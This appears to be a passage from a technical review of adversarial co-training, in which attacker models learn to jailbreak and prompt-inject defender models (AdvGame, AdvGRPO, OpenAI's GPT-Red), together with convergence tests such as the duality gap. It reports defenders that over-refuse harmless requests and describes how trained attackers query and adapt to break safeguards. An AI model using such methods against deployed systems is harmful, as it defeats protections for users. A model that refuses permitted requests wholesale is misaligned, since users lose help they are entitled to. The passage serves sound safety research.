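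Both models generate their training examples using a moving average of their recent weights. Unlike the averaging in the game $xy$, this averaging changes training as well as the reported solution. Paulus and colleagues state a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means keeping 95% of the old average at each update. Their printed formula would keep only 5%, so it is unclear how far the averages lag behind the current models.

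AdvGame updates both models after each batch. Paulus and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the potential instability of alternating optimization, but simultaneous updates are not generally more stable, as the game $xy$ showed. The tests below suggest that AdvGame depends heavily on its judge and its averaged models.

### The reported instability of GRPO

Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO. Its rewards fluctuated strongly, and the defender's validation reward became erratic and declined. The preference-based versions had smoother curves. The table gives attack success rates in percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender. Each change in the middle three rows applies to the DPO version.

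| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1 | 30.8 |
| No averaged models | 19.9 | 49.5 |
| GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 |

Training the attacker made little difference on HarmBench but halved attack success on WildJailbreak. The judge and the averaged models mattered more. When Paulus and colleagues removed either one, DPO did about as badly as GRPO or worse on HarmBench, and clearly worse on WildJailbreak.

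The GRPO version also used a judge that scored each output separately, so it may have performed worse partly because of the reward rather than the update rule. Separate scores may be less accurate than comparisons, and GRPO's normalisation can magnify small errors in them. Paulus and colleagues do not claim that GRPO always performs badly, and they say that better tuning or reward design might help.

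On Llama 3.1, GRPO reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 1.5%, compared with 6.4% for DPO. But the GRPO defender answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training. It would look like the best defender if judged by attack success alone, even though it came closest to refusing everything.

DPO did not fully avoid this problem, since its Llama defender answered only 69.9% of the harmless requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker that found too few difficult harmless prompts.

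### AdvGRPO and the alternation interval

Bullwinkel and colleagues train both the attacker and the defender with GRPO. GPT-4.1 scores each of the defender's replies from 0 to 1 according to how well it fulfils a harmful request. Training rewards the attacker for higher scores and the defender for lower ones. The attacker also gets a smaller reward for writing a coherent prompt that keeps to the request and follows the instructions the attacker was given.

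AdvGRPO uses GDPO, a variation on GRPO that normalises each of these rewards separately within its group, adds the results and rescales them across the batch. If training added the rewards before normalising, the one with the larger spread could outweigh the other.

The attacker first trains alone against GPT-4.1, then alternates with the defender every ten steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of this recipe with three random seeds each, using 300 training steps. The table gives mean attack success rates in percent, with standard deviations.

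| Training recipe | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 |
| No attacker pretraining | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 |

Switching every ten steps instead of every step lowered both averages by 1.1 points, which is less than the standard deviation between seeds, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that the interval matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues label the one-step version "w/o Alternating", but that version still updates the models in turn, so the experiment does not compare alternating with simultaneous updates either.

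A ten-step interval did no clear harm, unlike the extra classifier steps in the linear digit experiments. This may be because the learning rate was low and the KL penalty limited how far each model moved.

The evidence for attacker pretraining is stronger but still limited. Removing it raised the average attack success rate on all four safety benchmarks, but the 10.3-point increase on WildJailbreak is only about as large as its standard error. Results also varied three times as much between seeds without pretraining. If the scores were normally distributed and equally variable with and without pretraining, a difference in variability at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in eleven.

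In their main experiments, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the rewards fluctuated and then converged after about 500 steps, which is also the maximum length of a run. They used a cosine learning-rate schedule, which normally ends close to zero and could flatten the reward curves by itself.

### Why the defender can dominate

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when neither model has trained for its role, because resisting weak attacks is easier than finding effective ones. GRPO can make the defender's lead persist, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of attempts, and there are none if every attack fails. If each attack either succeeds or fails, with a 1% chance of success, only about 8% of AdvGRPO's groups of eight attempts would contain a success. With a 30% chance, 94% would.

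When no attack in a group succeeds, neither model gets a useful comparison to learn from. The attacker's rewards don't show which failed prompt was most promising, and the defender gets the same high reward for every reply. Learning can then stall because one model is too weak, even though the flat reward curves make training look as if it has converged.

AdvGRPO's graded scores provide more information than a success-or-failure label, but they can still all be close to zero. Because training rescales the combined advantages, the secondary reward for well-formed prompts could then dominate the update, and the attacker would learn to write clearer prompts that still fail.

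Pretraining gives the attacker enough successes to learn from. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker alone, its single-prompt success rate against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench rose from 33.0% to 79.5%. The defender also benefits, because its good and bad replies now receive different rewards.

The defender still learned something despite this dominance. Without attacker pretraining, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against it fell to 32.1%, compared with 85.9% for the original model in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main experiments.

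### Why attacks still became similar

A stronger attacker may still rely on only one approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attacks became less diverse during training, with most prompts using the same general framing.

The training objective itself encourages this. With a KL penalty, the best policy gives each prompt a probability proportional to

$$g_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid s)\,e^{R(p)/\beta},$$

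where $R(p)$ is the prompt's average reward. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the reference model and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal attacker uses the better one $e^6$, or about 400, times as often. GRPO changes the effective size of the rewards, so the exact ratio would differ in AdvGRPO. But collapse can be a consequence of optimising well, not just of a training failure.

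Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to keep the attacker's prompts diverse by rewarding less predictable tokens. This made the prompts somewhat more varied, but most of the variation was superficial, and attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. A stronger version made the text incoherent. Another method kept tokens about as unpredictable throughout training without reducing success, but the attacker still used much the same approach. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies instead, because different words can express the same attack.

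These tests used a fixed GPT-4.1 defender, so they do not directly conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that self-play increases diversity. In both studies, an attacker trained against a fixed defender became repetitive.

AdvGRPO pretrains its attacker to keep the defender from dominating, but this may carry this problem into co-training because the attacker has already specialised. The defender could then learn to resist one narrow type of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues say narrow attacks may explain why the defender performs worse on unfamiliar ones. They suggest training the attacker against a more diverse pool of defenders, among other remedies.

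### Weighing the evidence on GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues present AdvGRPO as evidence that GRPO can train the attacker and defender stably, despite Paulus and colleagues' results. Self-RedTeam cannot settle the disagreement because it uses REINFORCE++, although Paulus and colleagues describe its method as similar to GRPO.

The two groups also measured attack success differently. On HarmBench, the original Qwen2.5 model had an attack success rate of 31.6% in Paulus and colleagues' tests and 18.8% in Bullwinkel and colleagues'. The next table therefore gives each reduction as a percentage of that group's starting figure. The defender has 7 billion parameters in every row.

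| Training method | Reduction on HarmBench | Reduction on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, tested by Paulus and colleagues | 47 | 41 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 85 | 88 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 53 | 68 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 57 | 63 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 75 | 75 |

With attackers of the same size, AdvGRPO gave about as much protection as the GRPO version of AdvGame. The two groups' conclusions differ partly because Paulus and colleagues compare GRPO with a more effective DPO version, while Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise the improvement over the original model. The larger attacker made AdvGRPO's defender more robust but also reduced the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered, from 95.6% to 88.8%. These AdvGRPO figures come from single training runs.

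Differences in measurement also undermine one comparison of unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, Bullwinkel and colleagues report 95.6% compliance for AdvGRPO with the smaller attacker and 81.2% for AdvGame. But the original model scored 95.6% in their test and 82.4% in Paulus and colleagues' test, so most of the gap existed before either method trained the model.

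The groups also judge stability by different evidence. Paulus and colleagues point to fluctuating rewards, while Bullwinkel and colleagues emphasise that helpfulness stayed high in every version they tested. Both reports could be accurate, because high helpfulness rules out blanket refusal, but the attacker and defender could still be cycling.

The results show that GRPO can improve a defender, but not that it reliably brings the attacker and defender to an equilibrium. AdvGRPO's co-training experiments used only Qwen defenders, while AdvGame's GRPO version came closest to blanket refusal on Llama. Repeating AdvGRPO on Llama with several seeds would test whether its changes prevent that failure.

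## GPT-Red: one attacker trained against many defenders

The co-training systems from Liu, Paulus, Bullwinkel and their colleagues each train one attacker against one defender. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project at OpenAI, in which a single attacker, also called GPT-Red, learned to break many defenders. Training it took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

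GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, which uses text to make a model follow instructions it should ignore. The text can be in the user's message (direct injection) or in something the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email (indirect injection). OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. OpenAI produced all the results in *GPT-Red* itself and has not released the attacker.

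### The training loop

Each round of self-play has six steps:

1. Sample a task environment and one of the defenders.
2. Choose a goal for the attacker and the one place where it may write, such as a single tool result.
3. Let the attacker query the defender, study the replies and revise its attack before submitting a final version.
4. Check that the attack is valid, and give it a reward of zero if it is not.
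5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward both models and update both by reinforcement learning.

Without the validity check, the attacker could earn rewards by editing parts of the environment that no real attacker could reach.

The queries let the attacker adapt to whichever defender it faces, as the classifier's gradient does in Jiang and colleagues' image attacker. Wallace and colleagues also tested a frozen language model as the attacker and found that revising an attack over successive queries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

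### Why the rewards are usually asymmetric

In an indirect injection, the attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender earns one if it ignores the injected instructions and completes the user's task. If the defender resists the attack but abandons the task, neither side achieves its aim.

This removes the incentive for blanket refusal, because a defender that does nothing fails its task. Separate objectives also stop the attacker from getting reward just by making the task impossible, as in AdvGame. In direct injections, a program can often check whether the defender broke an instruction, and the rewards are often symmetric.

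With asymmetric rewards the game is not zero-sum, so the minimax theorems that make the order of moves irrelevant do not apply.

### Rising and falling attack success

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in controlled experiments on direct injections, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attack success rate against a given defender rose as the attacker found a weakness, fell as the defender learned to resist, and rose again when the attacker found another weakness. They describe this pattern as healthy learning.

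The curve alone does not support that description, because the attacker's score against the current defender also rises and falls in the game $xy$, where neither player makes progress. Pairing attackers and defenders saved at different points in training gives stronger evidence. On one instruction-following task, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. If training had cycled as it does in $xy$, the scores of successive attackers against one old defender $x_s$ would be $x_sy_t$, which rises and falls as $y_t$ goes round its orbit. The steady improvement is therefore evidence against a simple cycle during that run. It also means the earlier pairs were not at equilibrium, since a better attack on the same defender existed.

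The defenders' robustness to held-out direct injections also rose fairly steadily. It rose faster and further when the attacker was trained alongside them than when the attacker was frozen, even if the frozen attacker could query the defender. But the frozen attackers were prompted models with no training in attacking. A comparison with an attacker that was trained first and then frozen would have helped separate the benefit of a skilled attacker from the benefit of training both sides together.

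Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers alone. They report, without showing the data, that these attackers did well against the defender they had trained against, did worse against others, and were more prone to mode collapse.

### How a population changes the best attack

Co-training did not always prevent collapse either. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for these runs, but they found that adding defenders helped.

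A small example shows why it might. Suppose an attacker can choose among three attacks, with these chances of success:

| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker trained only against defender 1 should always use A. If it faces both defenders equally often but cannot tell them apart, it should always use C. Adding a second defender therefore changes which attack it repeats but does not make its attacks more varied. But if the attacker can identify the defender by querying it, it should use A on defender 1 and B on defender 2, which raises its success rate to 90%.

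In general, let $s_i(p)$ be the chance that attack $p$ works on defender $i$, which the attacker faces with probability $w_i$. Then

$$\sum_i w_i\max_p s_i(p)\;\ge\;\max_p\sum_i w_is_i(p).$$

The left-hand side is the best result for an attacker that can identify each defender, and the right-hand side is the best result for one that cannot. The two sides are equal if one attack is best against every defender. If C worked 95% of the time against both defenders, the attacker would again have no reason to use anything else. This fits Wallace and colleagues' observation that a population helps most when its members are robust to different types of attack.

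Training against a population of defenders may also reduce forgetting. Hamm and Mehra's classifier lost much of its resistance to an old attack when it was retrained on a new one. An attacker can similarly lose a skill that no longer works on its current opponent. If older defenders stay in the population, the attacker is still rewarded for using that skill.

The published evidence for specialisation comes from an early run against nine frozen defenders. When Wallace and colleagues tried attacks that had worked on one defender against the other eight, the attacks did not always work. The attacker had therefore learned to treat its opponents differently. Without a matching run against a single defender, this result does not show how much of the variety in attacks came from training against several. The frozen defenders could not adapt, so the run also provides no evidence about the stability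 of co-training.

### What the final model trained against

Wallace and colleagues started the final GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against "a suite of past defender models", up to and including GPT-5.5. In describing their general method, they say that the attacker and defenders trained simultaneously, and OpenAI repeats this in its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). But they don't make clear whether the past models were still learning during the final run. If those models were frozen, the attacker was training against several fixed targets, and the two sides could not have cycled. If they were learning, the controlled experiments are only indirect evidence that the larger run was stable.

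The main claims rest on different experiments:

| Claim | Experiment | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rises and dips | Controlled co-training | Training curve |
| Later attackers beat all saved defenders more often | Controlled co-training | Cross-checkpoint results |
| Attacker-only training generalises worse | Attacker-only runs | Description only |
| A single defender often leads to collapse | Preliminary co-training | Description only |
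| Attacks are specific to defenders | Early run, nine frozen defenders | Transfer results |
| GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red | Final GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 | Attack success rates |

It is unclear which experiment produced the rising and dipping curve, because the text presents it as part of the controlled experiments while its caption refers to a large self-play run.

According to OpenAI, GPT-Red finished training before the company used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 was not one of its training opponents. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker in the same way for previous releases. Across releases, the company therefore alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, with each turn lasting a full training run.

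### Results against GPT-5.6

In a held-out test of indirect injection, GPT-Red's attack success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. OpenAI ran the test on an internal copy of scenarios from a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), some of them OpenAI staff. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 while developing its attacks. The test left out the additional safeguards used in deployment, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

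OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) defines the rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defender, not as the share of scenarios that GPT-Red broke. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) lists rates of 3.77% for the flagship version of the model (Sol), 3.32% for a cheaper version (Terra) and 2.94% for the fastest and cheapest version (Luna).

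If every scenario received the same number of queries, a rate of 3.77% could mean that each scenario failed about once in 27 queries, or that about 4% of scenarios failed every time and the rest never did. The figure is therefore not comparable with GPT-Red's 84% success rate against GPT-5.1 on the same kind of test, which OpenAI measured as a share of scenarios. Human attackers succeeded in 13% of those scenarios.

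OpenAI's other results vary widely. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But on the strongest held-out attacks and on task types excluded from its robustness training, GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 and less than 23% on GPT-5.6.

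The improvement also seems limited to the attacks that GPT-Red trained on most. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to produce harmful content it should refuse. In OpenAI's separate jailbreak test, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

None of these results shows that GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 reached an equilibrium. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but the GPT-Red used in the tests had not trained against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also expect more robust models to help train stronger attackers, which would be impossible if the attacker already had its best response.

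### Independent tests since July 2026

Outside tests with existing attack methods gave mixed results. *Divide and Inject* (2026) found that attacks succeeded less often on Luna than on GPT-5.1: 37.0% versus 66.7% in an email setting, 7.4% versus 44.4% in a GitHub setting, and zero versus 37.0% in Slack. On another benchmark, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers broke Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, only slightly less often than the older GPT-5.5, at 20.8%.

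A better test of equilibrium is to train a new attacker against the finished model. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Climbing the Hill*, training a four-billion-parameter attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust frozen models. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 indirect-injection cases. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of ten attacks succeeded.

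| Models attacked during training | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model being tested | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4 | not given |
| GPT-5-nano, then the model being tested | 87.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 93.8 | 45.0 |

When the attacker trained against Terra alone, every attack failed at the start, which is the problem AdvGRPO addresses by pretraining its attacker. That result alone could have made Terra look secure. An attacker trained first against GPT-5-nano still failed in all 1,800 of its attempts on Terra. After it also trained against Luna, 1.9% of its attempts succeeded, which was enough for learning to continue.

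A defender can be too robust for an attacker to learn from, which complicates the expectation that more robust defenders will produce stronger attackers. Keeping older models in the population could help, but the failure with GPT-4o-mini suggests that beating a weak model may not prepare an attacker for a much stronger one.

Yin and colleagues' attacker also succeeded in between 21.8% and 95.4% of cases within ten attempts on six models it had never trained against. Attacker-only training can therefore generalise, at least when the attacker faces several targets in turn. Yin and colleagues did not compare their attacker with a co-trained one, so Wallace and colleagues could still be right that co-training generalises better.

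On a single attempt, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra, far above GPT-Red's rates of about 3%. The benchmarks and attack procedures differ, so the gap does not show that the small attacker is stronger than GPT-Red. The scores also include the GitHub tasks used in training. On the other two groups of tasks, the attacker still succeeded against Terra within ten attempts in 45.0% and 31.7% of cases.

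Yin and colleagues lacked the resources to train an attacker against Sol. Without further training, the attacker they had trained against Terra broke Sol within ten attempts in 7.3% of all cases and in 16.7% of the GitHub cases. The attacker that eventually broke Terra had a success rate of only 6.1% on those GitHub cases when its training began, so Sol may prove less robust once an attacker is trained against it.

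## How to tell whether an alternating run has converged

A flat loss curve can mean that two networks have reached an equilibrium, but it can also mean that one has stopped learning, or that the two are cycling and the plot averages the cycle away. An attacker can stop learning, for example, when all its attempts fail and therefore earn the same reward. To see how averaging hides a cycle, suppose both players in the game $xy$ must stay between −1 and 1, and alternating updates with a learning rate of 0.1 carry them around the equilibrium at a distance of about 0.5. Each lap takes about 63 steps, and the loss swings between roughly −0.125 and 0.125 twice per lap. A plot that averages over several hundred steps shows a nearly flat line close to zero, which is also the loss at the equilibrium.

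A changing loss or success rate does not prove that a run has failed. A target's loss can rise while the target becomes more robust, if the generator improves faster. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan, 2021) shows a GAN whose discriminator loss rose as training converged. GPT-Red's success rate rose and fell, although its later attackers generally beat the earlier ones.

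### The duality gap

A more direct test is to freeze each player in turn and see how much a newly trained opponent can gain. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, use this idea to monitor GANs. For a generator $\xi$ and a target $\theta$ with a shared loss $L$, the duality gap is

$$\mathrm{DG}(\xi,\theta)=\max_{\xi'}L(\xi',\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L(\xi,\theta').$$

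Adding and subtracting the current loss splits it into the two players' gains:

$$\Big[\max_{\xi'}L(\xi',\theta)-L(\xi,\theta)\Big]+\Big[L(\xi,\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L(\xi,\theta')\Big].$$

Neither gain can be negative, because a player can always keep its current weights. The gap is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium. If the players have different objectives, each player's gain is measured on its own objective.

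In the bounded game $xy$, suppose $x=0.3$ and $y=-0.4$, so the loss is −0.12. With $x$ frozen, the best $y$ is 1, which raises the loss to 0.3, a gain of 0.42. With $y$ frozen, the best $x$ is 1, which lowers the loss to −0.4, a gain of 0.28. The gap is the sum of these gains, 0.70, and in general it equals $|x|+|y|$. In the run that circles the origin at a distance of 0.5, the gap stays between about 0.5 and 0.71, so the cycling is visible in the gap even though it isn't in the averaged loss.

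The two terms of the gap are also useful separately. The first is the target's worst-case loss, which matters most to a defender who will discard the generator. When Grnarova and colleagues trained an unregularised GAN on CIFAR-10, the full gap had a correlation of only 0.32 with a standard measure of image quality, while the term that evaluates the GAN's generator alone had a correlation of 0.88. They suggest that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse.

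The gap doesn't show whether a run has converged when the generator corrupts training data, because the attacker can gain nothing while the victim's weights are frozen. The gap is therefore zero for any fully trained victim, even if the generator adds no noise.

### Why an imperfect opponent underestimates the gap

No one can find the exact best response for a large network. But any generator $\hat\xi$ gives a loss no higher than the maximum, and any target $\hat\theta$ gives a loss no lower than the minimum. Hence

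$$L(\hat\xi,\theta)-L(\xi,\hat\theta)\;\le\;\mathrm{DG}(\xi,\theta).$$

In the example with $x=0.3$ and $y=-0.4$, suppose each new opponent starts from the current weights and takes ten gradient steps of size 0.1. The new $y$ only reaches −0.1, a gain of 0.09, and the new $x$ only reaches 0.7, a gain of 0.16. The estimate is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.70. It takes 47 steps to reach 0.70.

Grnarova and colleagues also start the new opponents from the current ones and train them for a fixed number of steps. They use separate data for the original training, the search for new opponents and the final measurement, so that an opponent cannot score well just by memorising its training examples. The table gives their estimates for five GANs trained on points in eight clusters.

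| Clusters the GAN covered | Gap after 500 steps | After 1,000 | After 1,500 | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10.02 | 11.3 | 12.23 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 10.84 | 12.37 | 13.25 | 13.7 |

The five GANs ranked in the same order however long the search ran, so even rough estimates were enough to compare them, provided each search ran for the same number of steps. The estimates for the two collapsed GANs were still rising at 2,000 steps, which suggests that their true gaps are larger than estimated.

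An estimate well above zero, measured on separate data, is good evidence that the pair is not at an equilibrium. A small estimate may only mean that the search failed. For example, Yin and colleagues' attacker made no gain when it trained against GPT-5.6 Terra alone, but an attacker that had first trained on other models did.

This also limits what such tests can show about language-model games. The exploitability of a pair is the total amount that best-responding opponents can gain against it, though some game theorists divide this sum by two. Liu and colleagues' safety guarantee for approximate equilibria requires an upper bound on each player's possible gain. Training new attackers gives a lower bound, so it can show that a pair is far from equilibrium but not that the guarantee applies.

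### Stationary points that look like equilibria

Starting the search for new opponents from the current weights can fail completely. In *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) point out that if both gradients are zero, neither new opponent moves and the estimated duality gap is zero, whether or not the pair is an equilibrium.

The game $L=-\theta^2+2\theta\xi-\tfrac12\xi^2$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and $\xi$ between −2 and 2, is an example. Both gradients are zero at the origin, so the estimated gap there is zero. But with $\xi$ held at zero, the target can lower the loss from 0 to −1, so the true gap is 1.

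They fix this by adding a small random perturbation to the new opponent's starting weights. If $\theta$ starts at 0.01 instead of 0, each gradient step of size 0.1 increases it by 20%, so it reaches the limit in 26 steps and the estimate is correct. At a genuine local equilibrium, a small perturbation should make little difference, because the opponent returns to where it was.

### A good solution can have a positive gap

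The origin in that game is also the min-max solution, so training can succeed even when the gap is positive. A positive gap means only that the pair is not a Nash equilibrium, which may not have been the goal.

Sidheekh and colleagues trained a GAN on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and it produced realistic images. When they then continued training only the generator, its loss fell and the images got worse. The generator could still lower its loss while the discriminator stayed fixed, so the pair was not at an equilibrium.

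They therefore propose a proximal duality gap, which lets the follower respond a little when the leader moves. In the attack game with the target as leader, it replaces the loss in the second term with

$$L^\lambda(\xi,\theta')=\max_{\tilde\xi}\big\{L(\tilde\xi,\theta')-\lambda\|\tilde\xi-\xi\|^2\big\}.$$

For networks, the penalty is on the distance between the two networks as functions, not between their weights. At the origin of the quadratic game,

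$$L^\lambda(0,\theta')=\Big(\frac{1}{\tfrac12+\lambda}-1\Big)\theta'^2.$$

If $\lambda$ is at most one half, this is never negative and the proximal gap is zero, as it should be at a min-max solution. At $\lambda=\tfrac32$ the gap is one half, and it approaches the ordinary gap of 1 as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda=0$ the gap is the amount by which the target's worst-case loss exceeds its lowest possible value, and it does not depend on the current generator. Any report of a proximal gap therefore needs to include $\lambda$.

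### Attacker checkpoints against defender checkpoints

Training new opponents takes a lot of compute, but researchers can instead save copies of the attacker and defender at intervals and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. If both sides are making progress, later attackers should do better against each saved defender, and later defenders should do better against each saved attacker. If the run is cycling, these scores go up and down.

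Hamm and Mehra's repeated rounds of FGSM attack and retraining give a small table of this kind, with percent errors on MNIST at a bound of 0.3.

| Classifier | Attack from round 1 | Round 2 | Round 80 | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.3 | 56.6 | 8.7 | 98.3 |
| After round 1 | 1.5 | 89.2 | 8.0 | 89.2 |
| After round 2 | 84.1 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 76.4 |
| After round 80 | 35.2 | 11.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

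The early rounds were cycling. The error on the first attack fell to 1.5%, rose to 84.1% and fell again to 35.2%. A training curve would not show this, because each classifier's error on the attack it had just trained on stayed low, at 1.5%, 1.7% and 2.1%. By round 80 the classifier had made real progress against new attacks, though it still failed on about a third of the images from the first attack.

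The attacks did not get stronger in general. The attack from round 80 caused an error rate of 8.7% on the undefended classifier, compared with 98.3% for the first attack. This is unsurprising because FGSM starts afresh each round. A trained generator keeps its weights, so its later checkpoints ought to beat earlier defenders more often.

A fixed interval between checkpoints can hide a cycle, and irregular intervals avoid this. In the game $xy$ with a learning rate of 0.1, for example, saving the players every 63 steps would record them at almost the same point on every lap, so the table would show no cycle.

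Saved checkpoints can also be used to estimate the duality gap with little compute. Grnarova and colleagues picked the strongest opponent from those saved during the run instead of training new ones. This generally worked better when they included checkpoints from later in training as well as earlier ones. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the strongest possible opponent may never have appeared during the run. In the cycle at a distance of 0.5, no saved opponent goes much beyond ±0.5, so the estimate is only about half the true gap.

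### Targets retrained from scratch

Freezing the generator and training new targets from different random seeds shows whether the attack has overfitted to one network. In a min-max game, this test also estimates the target's gain in the duality gap. Training from scratch avoids starting the search at a stationary point, where it would stay.

Retraining a victim is the main test for corrupted training data, but one retrained victim is not enough, as the wide spread in Deep Confuse's two-class ImageNet results showed. Suppose one victim in five would learn something useful despite the noise. Three independent runs would include no such victim 51% of the time, and it would take 14 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

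An attack that works on new seeds but fails on a new architecture may still solve the original training problem, which included only one architecture. Averaging results over seeds and architectures would hide this difference, so the two sets of results should be reported separately.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test of the defender's robustness needs a frozen target and an attacker that is free to learn. A fixed set of attacks measures the loss at only a few choices of $\xi$, whereas an adaptive attacker searches for the $\xi$ that maximizes it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) argues that this difference matters for language models because defences that resist known attacks can fail against attackers who adapt to them. Wallace and colleagues give a similar reason for training GPT-Red, which is that a model can overfit to the patterns in a limited set of red-team prompts.

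An adaptive attack also needs to be a strong enough type. Hamm and Mehra's FGSM-trained classifiers resisted new FGSM attacks far better than they resisted newly trained attack networks, because FGSM adapts to the classifier but searches only a narrow range of attacks.

### Attack diversity beside success rate

A success rate of 80% could come from many different attacks or from one attack repeated. Measuring the diversity of attacks as well can reveal mode collapse, which matters if the attacks will later be used as training data. Wallace and colleagues make diversity an explicit goal because a varied attacker can supply useful training data for longer, without needing many specialised attackers.

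One measure is the effective number of tactics, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of attacks that use tactic $i$. Ten equally common tactics give a value of 10. Based on the tactic shares that Liu and colleagues report, the value is at most 2.4 for an attacker trained against a fixed defender and at least 3.7 with self-play.

Diversity should be measured at each checkpoint, because a collapsed generator can switch from one narrow type of output to another, and pooling outputs from the whole run would make it look varied. Grnarova and colleagues call this switching unstable mode collapse and found that it produced large, fluctuating duality gaps. In a stable collapse, where a GAN trained on MNIST kept drawing the same digit, the gap was flat but well above zero. A convergence check therefore has to consider the gap's value as well as whether it is flat.

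Low attack diversity is not always a failure, because a single attack may be the best response to the current defender. But if diversity and success against new defenders both fall, the attacker has probably specialised too much.

### Reporting the schedule that actually ran

These tests are hard to interpret if the published schedule is not the one that produced the networks. Kaplan, Xu and colleagues found such a discrepancy in adversarial regularisation, a privacy defence (*A Cautionary Tale*, 2023). The defence trains an attack model to identify which records were in a classifier's training data, and trains the classifier to be accurate while making this difficult. The released code updated the attack model for 52 batches and then the classifier for two, a ratio of 26 to 1, but a bug made the code use some batches more often than others, and the measured ratio was about 22 to 1.

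Kaplan and colleagues write that the two models were not really alternating as the published algorithm described. They compare the code's schedule to simultaneous updates because it switches between the models frequently. But it uses so many attack batches for each classifier batch that it seems closer to a nested scheme, in which the attack model nearly converges against the current classifier before the classifier is updated. They reproduced the results by choosing at random which model to update on each batch, with 20 attack updates for every classifier update on average, so the ratio probably mattered more than how the updates were grouped into blocks.

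The quadratic game shows how the ratio and the step size work together. Suppose the generator starts at zero and takes $k$ steps of size $\beta$ before the target moves. It reaches $2\theta\,(1-(1-\beta)^k)$, and the target's gradient is then

$$2\theta\,\big(1-2(1-\beta)^k\big).$$

The exact gradient of the worst-case loss is $2\theta$. With $\beta=0.1$, it takes seven generator steps to get the gradient's sign right, and 22 steps give about 80% of its exact value. With $\beta=0.01$, 22 steps still move the target in the wrong direction, and it takes 69 to correct the sign. A ratio of 22 generator steps to one target step is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rates.

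Restarting the generator can also affect whether a run converges. Suppose the generator takes one step of size 0.1 for each target step of size 0.025. The run converges if the generator keeps its weights between rounds, but if it restarts from zero every round, the target's distance from the solution grows by 4% per round. Restarts can still help with other problems, such as overfitting to one target model.

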